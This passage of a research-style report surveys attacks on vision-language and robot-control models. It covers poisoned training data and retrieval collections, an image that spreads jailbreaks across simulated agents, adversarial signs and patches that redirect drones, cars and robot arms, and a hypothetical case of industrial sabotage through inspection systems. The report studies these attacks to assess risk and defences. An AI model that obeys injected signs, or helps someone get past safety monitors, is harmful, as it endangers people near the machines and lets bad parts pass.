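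The poisoned pictures transferred between models, as do other pictures that only need to cause misrecognition. Pictures computed on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 also worked against LLaVA-1.5, though usually less well.

An attack on a single query requires someone to put an altered picture in front of the model each time. A poisoned model gives false answers about its users' own photographs, and the attacker doesn't have to predict when anyone will ask. But the attacker has to get material into the training set beforehand, and each group of poisoned pairs covers only one subject. It is unclear how the attack would work on larger training sets, because Xu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pairs but not the number of ordinary ones. A set of one million would need about 14,000 poisoned pairs if the proportion matters, but 50 might still be enough if the number matters.

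### Pictures planted in a searchable collection

Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection, such as a product catalogue or a company's files, and gives the model the items that best match the user's question. An attacker who can add items to the collection can manipulate the model's answers without influencing its training. To succeed, the search has to rank the planted item above genuine ones, and the model has to base its answer on it. If the search returns the planted item for 80% of questions and the model gives the attacker's answer in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds 56% of the time.

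*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on questions that users submit with a picture, such as a request to name the building in a photograph of the White House. For each question, the researchers added five items to a collection of 481,782 pictures with accompanying texts. In the simplest version, each item combined the user's picture and question with a false description. Eight models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average, and correct answers fell from 94% to 2%.

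This version used unaltered pictures to help the search find the planted items, and the accompanying text supplied the false answer. In a second version, the picture matched the false text, and pixel changes made it resemble the user's picture to the search program. It succeeded 90% of the time. In both versions, the attacker knew the picture and the question in advance, which would be rare outside the laboratory. The paper reports results for 50 questions from this collection.

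In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) planted one false item for each text-only question. On one set of questions, an attacker with no access to the system got the model to give the attacker's chosen answer up to 46% of the time, and an attacker who knew the search model's internal numbers reached 57%. On another set, where the model received two items for each question, it gave the chosen answer at most 23% of the time. The researchers suggest that a genuine item next to the false one gave the model a chance to answer correctly.

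They also tried to spoil every answer with a single planted item. Pictures and texts occupy different regions of the embedding space, so a picture whose embedding is moved into the text region can match any question better than a genuine picture does. When the attacker had access to every part of the system, this attack reduced correct answers on the second set of questions from 21–26% to less than 1%. On the first set, between 2% and 23% of answers remained correct, so the 0% in the paper's abstract does not apply to all the results. The attack made the model reply "sorry" whatever the user asked, which can put a service out of action but does not misinform users.

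A false answer must fit the question to be convincing, which limits how many questions one picture can target. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) describes a compromise in which the attacker alters one page in a document collection, aiming to produce the same answer to a group of questions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most earlier attacks assume the attacker knows what users will ask, and drops that assumption.

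More recent models still have the problem. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the false evidence in the picture, without any text from the attacker. They used image-editing software to change the detail that a question was about, such as the number of toes on a photographed rooster. A general caption would still describe a rooster, so the search would treat the picture as relevant, and a question about toes would then direct the model to the altered feet. A person who looked closely would see the same false evidence, so the picture is not an adversarial image.

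Liang and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 1,260 questions. In collections of 30,000 pictures, the attack succeeded 40–65% of the time, depending on the model and the search method. The planted picture made models give the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average, even on questions they had answered correctly without looking anything up. Changes of colour worked best, at 87%, and changes of layout worst, at 54%.

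These rates probably overstate what would happen in a specialised collection. The other pictures were everyday scenes from COCO and a similar set, Flickr30k, so few of them closely resembled a planted picture of a particular bird or building. Planted pictures were also retrieved less often from larger collections. With one search model, the rate on COCO fell from 89% among 1,000 pictures to 67% among 30,000. The rates also exclude the 27% of attempts in which the software failed to produce a suitable edit.

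A planted item can mislead anyone whose question retrieves it, including people who never upload a picture. It stops working once somebody removes it from the collection, unlike a false association learned in training.

### One picture among many agents

Agents that store pictures and show them to other agents could spread an altered picture without further help from the attacker. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5. Each agent had its own personality, a short memory of recent conversations and an album of up to ten pictures.

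In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the picture to its own album, replacing the oldest picture if the album was full. The researchers computed pixel changes that made agents choose the altered picture whenever they had it and write harmful text when they saw it.

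Let c_t be the share of agents that carry the picture in round t. Let β be the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the picture to a partner without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in one round. On average, in a large population,

c_{t+1} = (1 − γ)·c_t + β·c_t·(1 − c_t) / 2

The first part is the number of carriers that keep the picture, and the second is the number of new carriers. The second part is divided by 2 because only half of the agents answer questions in a given round, and only those can receive the picture. While carriers are rare, their number is multiplied by about 1 + β/2 − γ each round. If β is greater than 2γ, the picture spreads until the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise, the infection dies out.

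The table applies the equation to 1,000 agents, of which 10 carry the picture at the start. In both cases β is 0.8.

| Round | Carriers if 10% lose the picture each round | Carriers if 50% lose it each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 122 | 3 |
| 20 | 592 | 1 |
| 30 | 744 | 0 |

In the first case, the number of carriers levels off at 750. In the second, 2γ is 1.0, which is more than β, so the picture disappears. A defence therefore doesn't have to block every transmission if agents lose the picture quickly enough.

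In simulations with 256 agents, about 90% had produced the harmful text at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. Albums of only two pictures slowed the spread. When the researchers allowed only smaller pixel changes, some attempts failed because agents carrying the picture passed it on but stopped writing the harmful text, so spread alone is a poor measure of harm.

The paper's title claims that a single image can jailbreak a million agents. The researchers did use a single image, but in the largest simulation they placed copies of it in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. According to their equation, starting with one agent would add about 14 rounds if every transmission succeeded and no agent lost the image. In another test, the agents wrote a command to "purge" humans, but it called a placeholder function that only printed a message, so on the scale of severity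 this counts as following an unwanted instruction rather than taking a harmful action.

### How far the assumptions hold in 2026

The simulated agents kept pictures from earlier conversations and sent them to other agents. Claude does part of this, because it keeps earlier images within a conversation. But an infection spreads only if agents also choose old pictures and forward them, and nobody appears to have published figures on how many deployed agents do this.

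Random pairing is the least realistic assumption. It gives every agent the same chance of meeting any other, but an agent that works for one person or company will mostly deal with the same few partners. An infection might therefore never leave the group in which it started. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studied a different attack on language-model agents, found very uneven spread. Among agents infected well before the end of the runs, 43% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most accounted for 62% of the spread. An average rate doesn't show these differences, and a few well-connected agents could spread an infection more than thousands of others.

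The assumption that all agents run the same model is partly realistic, because many products use the same few commercial models. The attack can also work without it, as Gu and colleagues infected a population of half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP agents with a picture computed against both models. But the attacker needed white-box access to both, so agents built on open models are more exposed. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), a later study of defences, ran its main experiments with 128 agents on one shared open model and acknowledged that this makes the attack spread more easily.

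The simulation may understate the risk in one respect. Pictures with plainly written instructions infected no agents in 2024, but newer models read text in images much better, so an attacker might no longer need to calculate pixel changes. However, newer models are also trained more to resist injected instructions, and only a test could show which change matters more.

The rate at which deployed agents would lose a picture is also unknown. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses a similar equation to project how another attack would spread between agents, and assumes that occasional human oversight clears 5% of infections per cycle. The rate would be much higher if an operator wiped every agent's memory overnight.

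### From success rates to audiences

The number of people an attack misleads is roughly

n × s × b

where n is the number of people who ask a question that the attack affects, s the share who receive the false answer, and b the share of those who believe it. With a success rate of 50%, an attack that reaches 200 people and convinces half of those who receive the false answer misleads 50. If it reaches two million and convinces one in ten, it misleads 100,000.

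Poisoning experiments measure s and can show how it changes with the number of planted pictures or the size of a collection. Simulations can show which conditions let a picture spread and which make it die out. None of these experiments, even those with a million simulated agents, measured n or b among real users.

Researchers could estimate how much people believe false answers by giving volunteers answers based on planted pictures and comparing their views with those of people who received correct answers. Outsiders would find it harder to measure how often users see such false answers, because the companies that run the models and the image collections hold the records of users' questions and the pictures the search returned.

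## Experiments with robots, drones and vehicles

A false answer about a photograph does damage only if somebody believes it, but when a vision-language model controls a machine, software turns the model's answer into movement. The attacker also loses some control, because the printed image reaches the model through a camera, and distance, angle, glare and blur change how it looks.

Researchers have attacked two types of system. In one, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o receives the camera image and outputs a command such as "stop", which ordinary control software carries out. In the other, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written task directly into robot movements.

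### Signs that change a written command

Printed words had misled models in real scenes before anyone used them to interfere with a machine's commands. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to study a photograph and a question about it, choose a plausible wrong answer, and pick a surface where added words would look natural. An image generator then drew the words in. The researchers also printed such words, placed them in the real scene and photographed it again. The new photographs still misled GPT-4o. In a preliminary test on LLaVA-1.5, words worked best when they suited both the question and the scene.

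Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs to change what a machine does. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", and embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. Their attacker can put up a printed sign or a display where the camera will see it, but can't touch the machine or break into its software. They tested three tasks:

- **Landing.** A drone must make an emergency landing and choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
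- **Driving.** DriveLM, a research system, asks a model a series of questions about the views from six cameras and then picks an action. The attacker might want a car that has stopped at a crossing to drive on while people are still walking across.
- **Tracking.** CloudTrack helps a drone find a vehicle from a description. One program finds all the cars in view, and a vision-language model decides which of them fits. The attacker wants an ordinary car to pass for a particular police car.

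The drone pictures came from simulators and the driving pictures from cameras on real streets. The researchers inserted the signs digitally.

SceneTAP composes new words for each picture, so its attacker has to know exactly what the camera will see. CHAI looks for one sign that works from many viewpoints. In simplified form, the task is to

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, w, a)) = yᵢ]

Here f is the model, p is the prompt that describes its task, and Iᵢ is one picture of the scene. The function g adds a sign with wording w and appearance a, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants the model to give. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that command and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works.

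The attacker sees only the model's answers and so can't use the gradient method from the pixel experiments. Burbano and colleagues search in two stages. In the first, another language model generates short phrases, is told which ones worked, and generates more until it has a short list. In the second, a program tests signs that combine these phrases with different colours, keeps the most successful signs, and uses their phrases and colours more often in the next round.

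To find out which part of the search mattered more, the researchers switched off one part at a time. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

| Task | Tuned colours, no search for wording | Phrases from the list, plain colours | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Driving (orders to proceed only) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Tracking | 0.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

In every row, the attack weakened more without the search for wording than without the search for colours. In the tracking task, no choice of colours could make an unsuitable phrase work. This makes sense because the wording determines which command the model is likely to give, while colour mainly affects how easily the model reads the words and how much they stand out. Colour still made a large difference in the landing task, but the researchers tried every phrase on their list in plain colours, so weaker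 phrases may account for part of that difference.

### Success rates on GPT-4o and InternVL

Burbano and colleagues designed the signs using one set of pictures and tested them on new ones. They attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a much smaller open model. The figures in brackets show how often the model gave the attacker's answer for the new pictures without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, design pictures | GPT-4o, new pictures | InternVL, design pictures | InternVL, new pictures |
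|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 72.8% | 71.4% (0%) | 66.4% | 52.2% (21.9%) |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% (2.1%) | 54.7% | 51.3% (33.1%) |
| Tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% (0%) | 92.5% | 66.5% (15.0%) |

The paper gives the highest tracking rate as 95.5% in its introduction and 93% in its conclusion, and does not explain the difference from the table. The discrepancy is too small to change the result.

GPT-4o, the more capable model, was also easier to control, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. InternVL's rates are harder to interpret because it often made the wrong choice without an attack. In the drone task, it picked the crowded roof about one time in five with no attacker present, which would already make a drone unsafe to fly. In the driving task, the sign raised its rate of wrong choices on new pictures by only 18 percentage points.

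On the design pictures, SceneTAP changed GPT-4o's answer in 6.3% of landing cases and 77.0% of tracking cases. The claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective is therefore based on the landing results, while in tracking the gap was 15 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues had to adapt SceneTAP to these tasks because it was built to change answers about a picture.

CHAI also tests designing a separate sign for each landing picture, as SceneTAP does. Success on GPT-4o rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. An attacker who doesn't know where the drone will be when it photographs the ground would do better with a sign that suits many views.

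All these tests used still pictures, but the researchers also simulated landings in which the drone kept moving and the model kept receiving new views. With no sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign declared the roof with debris safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The model treated the written claim as better evidence than its own view of the roofs, explaining that the clear one "appears empty but lacks any explicit indication".

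### A trial with a small vehicle

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them with a small robotic car in a hallway. A second robotic car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the model to tell the car to proceed. The researchers put the sign on the blocking car or beside it, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
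|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the blocking car | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the blocking car and the sign, and warned that the vehicle "could collide with walls or objects in the hallway". The model still ordered the vehicle forward, giving as its reason that the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Such explanations don't always reveal what produced an answer, but this one contained both the warning and the order, so a person or a second program reading it could have caught the contradiction before the vehicle moved.

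In the tests without a sign, the researchers also removed the objects that held the signs, and they report no test with a blank or harmless sign. The missing objects might therefore explain a little of the difference, but the words on the sign probably caused most of it, since the model referred to the sign.

The paper defines a successful attack in this trial as one that makes the car move forward and collide. But it describes evaluating photographs from the car's camera and reports no collisions. The percentages seem to measure how often the model gave the wrong command for a single photograph. A moving car receives new commands continually. If it needed five consecutive commands to proceed before it hit the obstacle, and the model's answers were independent, a rate of 87.8% per answer would produce a collision 52% of the time. Answers to nearly identical pictures are probably not independent,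 so the true collision rate could be much higher. Measuring it would require a test with the car in motion.

### Robots that write no command

A vision-language-action model leaves no sentence for anyone to check. The best-known open example, OpenVLA, receives a camera image and a task such as "put the bottle in the pot", and its output at each step is a set of seven values:

A = [ΔPₓ, ΔP_y, ΔP_z, ΔRₓ, ΔR_y, ΔR_z, gripper]

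Of the seven numbers, the first three move the robot's hand in space, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes the gripper. In OpenVLA, each number takes one of 256 values between a minimum and a maximum. According to *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA represents these values with some of the language model's output tokens, and software converts each token into a physical amount. A program can reject a movement that is too fast or leaves the permitted area, but it's much harder to tell from the seven numbers whether the robot is reaching for a bottle or for something next to it.

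After each movement, the model receives a new picture and chooses the next movement, so errors can add up. A robot hand that strayed by one millimetre in the same direction at each of 200 steps would end up 20 centimetres from its target. But the model can also use a later picture to correct the error, so a successful attack has to keep working while the robot moves.

Most experiments on these models use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the camera's view. The patch contains no readable instruction, and the attacker usually computes it with the gradient method.

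### Attacks that make a task fail

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) presented one of the first such studies, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. Shifting OpenVLA's chosen movement by one step hardly changes the robot's path, so they computed patches that pushed the chosen movements as far as possible from the correct ones.

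In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and all of them with the most effective patches. The comparison with random noise indicates that the pattern caused the failures, not just the presence of a new object. Patches computed on one version of OpenVLA also worked on versions trained for other tasks, which is consistent with the earlier finding that attacks transfer best between models with a common origin.

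The researchers then printed a patch and ran 100 trials with a real robot arm that grasped, placed and handled objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials. They don't report how often the arm failed without the patch, so it might have failed in some of these trials anyway.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could use images from the robot's entire task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, a different team, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), let the attacker see only the beginning of the task. Their method places a patch where the model's attention is strongest, then computes a pattern for it that draws attention away from the objects named in the task and bends the robot's path. The patch has to stay fixed while the robot finishes.

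With a moderate number of early images, 81% of simulated tasks failed. The best patch from the 2024 study, computed under the same limits, led to clearly fewer failures. But the two papers' simulated rates are hard to compare directly. In the 2026 study, only 12% of a group of long tasks failed with one of the older patches, while the 2024 study had measured a 46% failure rate on that group with no patch. The later paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

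Its physical trial is clearer because the researchers ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch was a printed square 18 centimetres wide, mounted to face an overhead camera.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, replaced the flat patch with a patterned sphere that could lie among the objects on a table. They attacked two models, Pi0 and RDT, which produce continuous movements instead of choosing from fixed steps. Their method uses only the robot's behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need access to the models' internals, but it requires a simulator and a great many trial runs. The computation took about a week.

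Across 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the sphere cut average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the setting. The paper writes these drops as percentages, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. On a clear table, Pi0's success rate fell from about 75% to 36%. On a table with changing light and extra objects, it fell from about 35% to 2%.

| Trial on a real robot | Success without the attack | Success with it |
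|---|---|---|
| Bottle into a pot, printed patch | 72% | 12% |
| Toy moved between two bowls, printed patch | 58% | 8% |
| Five two-armed tasks, RDT, patterned sphere | 43% | 18% |
| Five two-armed tasks, Pi0, patterned sphere | 60% | 28% |

Even without an attack, these robots failed between a quarter and more than half of the time, so no one could yet rely on them to do these tasks unsupervised.

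Yang, Liu and colleagues report no test with a plain sphere, so some of their sphere's effect may come from the presence of an unfamiliar object rather than from the pattern on its surface. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that an ordinary patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate in simulation from 23.5% to 39.5%. The name "universal adversarial object" is also broader than the experiment supports, because the researchers computed the pattern using both of the models they attacked and did not test it on others.

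### Making a machine do something chosen

When an attack makes a robot drop a bottle, the task fails, but the attacker hasn't chosen where the bottle falls. Someone who wanted to sabotage a particular process might need that control. As with altered photographs, this is harder to achieve than simply causing a failure.

CHAI is designed to make a system follow a command the attacker has chosen. It made GPT-4o tell the small car to proceed, and it made the simulated drone land on a particular roof. The attacker can choose only among commands the system already accepts, such as making a driving system turn left at the wrong moment.

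Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested a targeted version of their patch on vision-language-action models, aiming to stop a simulated robot from moving along or rotating around a chosen axis. The robot's range of movement along that axis shrank noticeably, and it failed most of its tasks. The attack did not make the robot carry out a different task.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports the clearest physical case. A robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when someone brought a printed patch into the camera's view. The arm moved to the position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when the patch disappeared and returned to the chosen position when the patch came back. Because the behaviour followed the patch each time, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the demonstration involved one arm and one task, and holding still in a chosen place is a simple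 behaviour.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack that steers a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacker drives in front of the car and shows it a series of computed patterns on a display. A rear-facing camera records how the car responds, and software changes the pattern to keep the car on its way to that destination. The paper reports high success rates against two driving systems. The attacker has to stay in front of the victim for the whole trip, which would be difficult in traffic and would give a witness or a camera plenty of time to record the attacker's car.

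### Whether anyone or anything came to harm

None of these studies reports an injured person or a damaged machine. In the car trial, the researchers kept people out of the pictures and measured the commands. The drone landed in debris only in a simulator. Wang and colleagues (2024) saw the real arm move erratically and considered this a serious danger to people nearby, but they reported no speeds, forces or collisions. Their judgement is reasonable, since an arm that swings unpredictably can hit someone. The severity of the injury would depend on the arm's strength and speed and on whether an interlock stops it in time.

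Spoiled production also counts as damage at the fourth level of severity. If a packing robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12%, its owner would lose output even if the robot never touched anyone. Laboratory results don't show how long this would last in a business, where a worker might notice the failures within minutes and remove the patch.

### What the attacker has to know

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the machine's general task and the exact prompt its developer wrote. They note that developers sometimes publish such prompts and that others leak. Knowing the prompt helps because the language model that proposes phrases receives it and can reuse its words. In the police-car example, the sign used terms from the description of the drone's target. The attacker is also assumed to be able to query the same model beforehand. Someone who only sees an unfamiliar drone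 overhead has neither advantage, so the reported success rates don't apply to them.

People can also read the signs, so they might notice an attack. Burbano and colleagues gave examples of signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English that also changed GPT-4o's driving commands. They suggest that foreign words would attract less suspicion, although speakers of those languages would still understand them. A display could also show the message only briefly. There may be nobody to read a sign on a roof or in front of a delivery robot with no operator nearby. A passer-by who saw a sign telling traffic to proceed might mistake it for a badly placed road sign.

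Patches and patterned spheres carry no readable message, but they usually require more technical access. The 2026 patch attack needs some of the model's internal information and a view of the robot's first movements, so according to the paper it doesn't cover fully closed systems. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tries to remove this requirement with a patch meant to work on models the attacker has never examined. Printed patterns seem less useful against general-purpose models. When Burbano and colleagues tried one on an open LLaVA model in the landing task, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time. Even a patch covering 64%, which anyone would notice, succeeded only 40% of the time.

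The machines were also simpler than many that companies might use. Burbano and colleagues attacked general-purpose models without special training for driving or flying. They left the effect of such training to later work, but doubt it would remove the weakness unless it included examples of attacks.

### Newer models and defences

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so CHAI's success rates may not hold for the models of 2026. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on related tasks. In CHAI's driving test, the model has to decide for itself what the car should do, whereas Chang and colleagues gave the model an explicit instruction from its user and put conflicting text in the picture. In one task, a user might ask a household robot to put a credit card on a shelf while the picture contains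 a written instruction to throw it away. The other task was to edit a photograph.

Plain text in a corner of the picture rarely changed the model's plan. In one comparison, misleading text succeeded in 8.0% of cases on GPT-4o, 5.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% on GPT-5. These low rates don't show that newer models have solved the problem, because GPT-4o also resisted most of these attacks, yet CHAI controlled it in 73% to 92% of cases. The two studies' results differ largely because their tests differed. Chang and colleagues gave the model a clear instruction to follow and did not search for effective words and colours in their basic attack.

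GPT-5 also took helpful text into account in only 3.7% of cases when Chang and colleagues included notices such as a warning that a microwave oven was out of use. A robot that ignores every sign can't be misled by false ones, but it will also miss real warnings. Burbano and colleagues object to filtering out all text because self-driving cars need to understand the signs that road workers hold up.

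Chang and colleagues propose a defence that is meant to preserve useful signs. One model lists any instructions visible in the scene, another judges whether the machine should follow them or the user, and a third makes the plan. With this defence, misleading text succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases on any of the seven models. Six of them followed helpful text at least 90% of the time, while DeepSeek-VL did so only 38% of the time. On Gemini, listing the instructions without judging them raised the success rate of misleading text from 5.5% to 36.0%, presumably because it drew the planner's attention to words it would otherwise have ignored.

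Chang and colleagues say that both the weakness and the defence carried over to a physical system. Their defence may still be vulnerable to CHAI. CHAI's search needs only a system's answers, so an attacker could run it against all three models together and look for signs that the judging model accepts.

Defences against patches have done poorly on robot tasks. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their patches against four existing defences on OpenVLA, and the patches defeated most of them. Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed or blurred every camera image before the model received it, which lowered the average failure rate only from 81% to about 80%. Unlike ImageProtector's faint pixel changes, a printed patch can use strong colours and large shapes that survive ordinary blurring.

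## Industrial sabotage as a scenario

No published experiment appears to have used an image to sabotage a working plant through a vision-language model, so such an attack remains hypothetical. Its plausibility depends on each step that would lead to the damage. A saboteur would face obstacles that most robot experiments leave out, such as fences, safety switches and staff who notice when a machine behaves abnormally.

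### Five conditions

For an image to cause sabotage, five conditions have to hold:

1. A model receives pictures from the plant.
2. The attacker can put a picture where the model will see it.
3. The model's output reaches a machine, or a person who acts on it.
4. No independent check stops the result.
5. The damage is large enough to matter.

The model also has to fall for the picture. If s is the attack success rate, and p₁ to p₅ are the chances that each condition holds once the earlier ones do, then

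P(sabotage) = s × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Laboratory studies mostly measure s, the attack's success rate against the model. If s is 88% and each of the five conditions has an invented 50% chance of being met, the combined probability is less than 3%. Nobody has measured the real values, which must differ greatly between plants.

Evidence for the first condition is growing, but much of it comes from companies that sell the systems. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a reference design for a "factory manager" agent, which directs other agents that handle inspection, material transport and worker safety. NVIDIA names Advantech, Foxconn, Pegatron and Wistron as the first manufacturers to deploy such agents, although it describes Foxconn and Pegatron as still building theirs. Advantech already uses its agent in its own factories to manage energy use for lighting and air conditioning. Pegatron also uses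 NVIDIA's video-analysis software across its factories.

Independent evidence suggests adoption is at an early stage. *Machine Learning-Powered Vision for Robotic Inspection in Manufacturing*, a review of 51 studies, found that 77% of the systems were prototypes or pilots and 23% had reached full industrial use. The review covers machine learning in general, so the share in full industrial use could be lower for vision-language models alone.

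A model's position in a plant's systems affects the third condition. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies sort a company's systems into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines.

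There is hardly any direct evidence for the second condition. A supplier could print something on a part or its packaging, and a contractor could send in a drawing. Either would be easier than hanging a sign inside a guarded building, but no study appears to have measured how often outsiders could show a plant's model a picture.

### Defective parts that pass inspection

Many inspection systems learn what an intact product looks like and give each new picture an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the plant rejects the part. To get a defective part accepted, an attacker has to push its score below the threshold. The gradient method works for this much as it does against language models.

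In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked ten existing detectors and their own on MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs. They measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen defective part higher than a randomly chosen intact one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Detector | Unaltered pictures | Pictures altered by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
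| Seven standard detectors | 98.0–99.9% | 0.0–13.7% |
| Three earlier detectors meant to resist attacks | 61.5–71.6% | 4.9–11.0% |
| PatchGuard | 88.1% | 71.1% |

The results are far below 50% because the attack lowered the scores of defective parts and raised those of intact ones, which reversed their order. A saboteur who wanted defective parts to pass would alter only their pictures, so the table doesn't show what share of defects would get through. The attack required white-box access and changed the digital files directly. PatchGuard resists the attack, but it is clearly less accurate than the standard detectors when there is no attack.

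*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes tests based on inspection tasks from two manufacturers, Philips Consumer Lifestyle in the Netherlands and Iber-Oleff, which makes plastic components in Portugal. Training on altered pictures was the best defence overall, but every defence failed against two gradient attacks. In the paper's example, the attacker has compromised the inspection camera. An attacker with that much control could send the system an old picture of a good part, without calculating any pixel changes.

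An attacker without access to the camera would have to put the pattern on the product. Inspection cameras usually photograph each part from the same position and in the same light, which helps the attacker. Bailey and colleagues found that a small patch worked far better when its position in the picture was fixed. But the pattern would have to survive printing, and workers might notice it.

These experiments attacked dedicated detectors, which cannot follow written instructions. No published experiment appears to have used planted pictures or text against an inspection system built on a vision-language model, though researchers are developing such systems. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) concludes that standard tests overstate how well text can steer current systems. A system that responds only weakly to its operator's wording might also ignore words printed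 on a part, but this would need to be tested.

The agent in *ADClaw* (2026) compares parts with matching pictures of intact ones and records each measurement and the image area it came from. These records could help a person find out why a defective part passed, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent the error, because altered pixels could distort the measurements too.

### A robot cell given a wrong command

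A robot cell is a work area, usually fenced, in which one or more robots do a fixed job. Traditional industrial robots repeat programmed movements and can't respond to a sign. The risk arises when a manufacturer lets a vision-language model choose what the robot does next.

*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots run by foundation models, which include language, vision-language and vision-language-action models. The review found that an attack using a printed patch or sign works only if the object is visible, well placed and seen from a suitable angle, which limits its practical use. Some studies included trials on real robots, but it is unclear whether their results apply to other robots, cameras and controllers. Many tests of model-level defences checked only whether the model's written answer looked safe, although a robot can refuse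 in words and still make the dangerous movement.

Suppose a sign makes the model order a robot to move while a worker is inside the cell. An interlock on the gate cuts the robot's power whenever the gate is open. It doesn't read signs or take orders from the model. As an illustrative calculation, let the attack succeed 88% of the time, about the rate at which a sign on the blocking car misled GPT-4o in the trial by Burbano and colleagues, and let the interlock fail once in 1,000 demands:

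0.88 × 0.001 = 0.00088

The guarded accident would then happen in about 0.09% of attempts, or roughly 1 in 1,136. Neither number comes from a real robot cell, and the calculation assumes that the interlock fails independently of the attack.

If the attacker made 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one accident would be about 59%. But the interlock would have stopped the robot about 879 times, and somebody would almost certainly have investigated. A more realistic danger is an interlock that has already broken without anyone knowing. A faulty switch stays faulty until someone tests or repairs it, and until then any successful command could cause the accident.

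The interlock also doesn't prevent lost production. In this example it stops the robot in almost 88% of attempts, which would be enough for a saboteur who only wanted to hold up the line.

The result is very different if the safety check is a second vision-language model. Gong and colleagues warn that such a monitor may share the weaknesses of the model it supervises, and they recommend monitors that fail in different ways. Suppose the sign also deceives the monitor in half the cases where it deceives the first model. The dangerous command would then get through in 0.88 × 0.5 = 44% of attempts, even if the monitor rarely made mistakes on ordinary pictures.

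### Damage that no interlock senses

An interlock responds to a particular dangerous condition, such as an open gate, excessive pressure or an overheated motor. It does not detect a weak solder joint or a slightly loose screw. A robot can assemble a whole batch badly without entering a forbidden area, and an inspection system can pass that batch without any machine exceeding a limit. The 0.09% figure therefore does not measure the risk of slightly defective products.

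An attack on an inspection system could let many defective products through. NVIDIA reports that a system developed for Cooler Master, which makes computer parts, finds 99.6% of defects. On a hypothetical line that makes 100,000 parts a day, 1,000 of them defective, a system with that detection rate would miss four defective parts a day. If an attack made it miss half of them, 500 would pass each day.

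Ordinary quality control could still discover this. If an inspector tested 50 randomly chosen parts by hand each day, the chance of finding at least one of the missed defects would be about 22% on a given day and 92% within ten days. By then, however, the plant might have shipped almost 5,000 defective parts. The loss would be small for decorative covers but could be severe for brake components. A saboteur who caused fewer defects would do less damage each day but could remain undetected for longer.

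### An assistant that misreads a screen or a drawing

Control rooms display temperatures, pressures and alarms on screens, and engineers plan plants with drawings that show how pipes, valves and sensors connect. A worker might show a screen or drawing to an AI assistant and ask what to do. If the assistant mistook one valve for another, an authorized worker could give a machine the wrong command.

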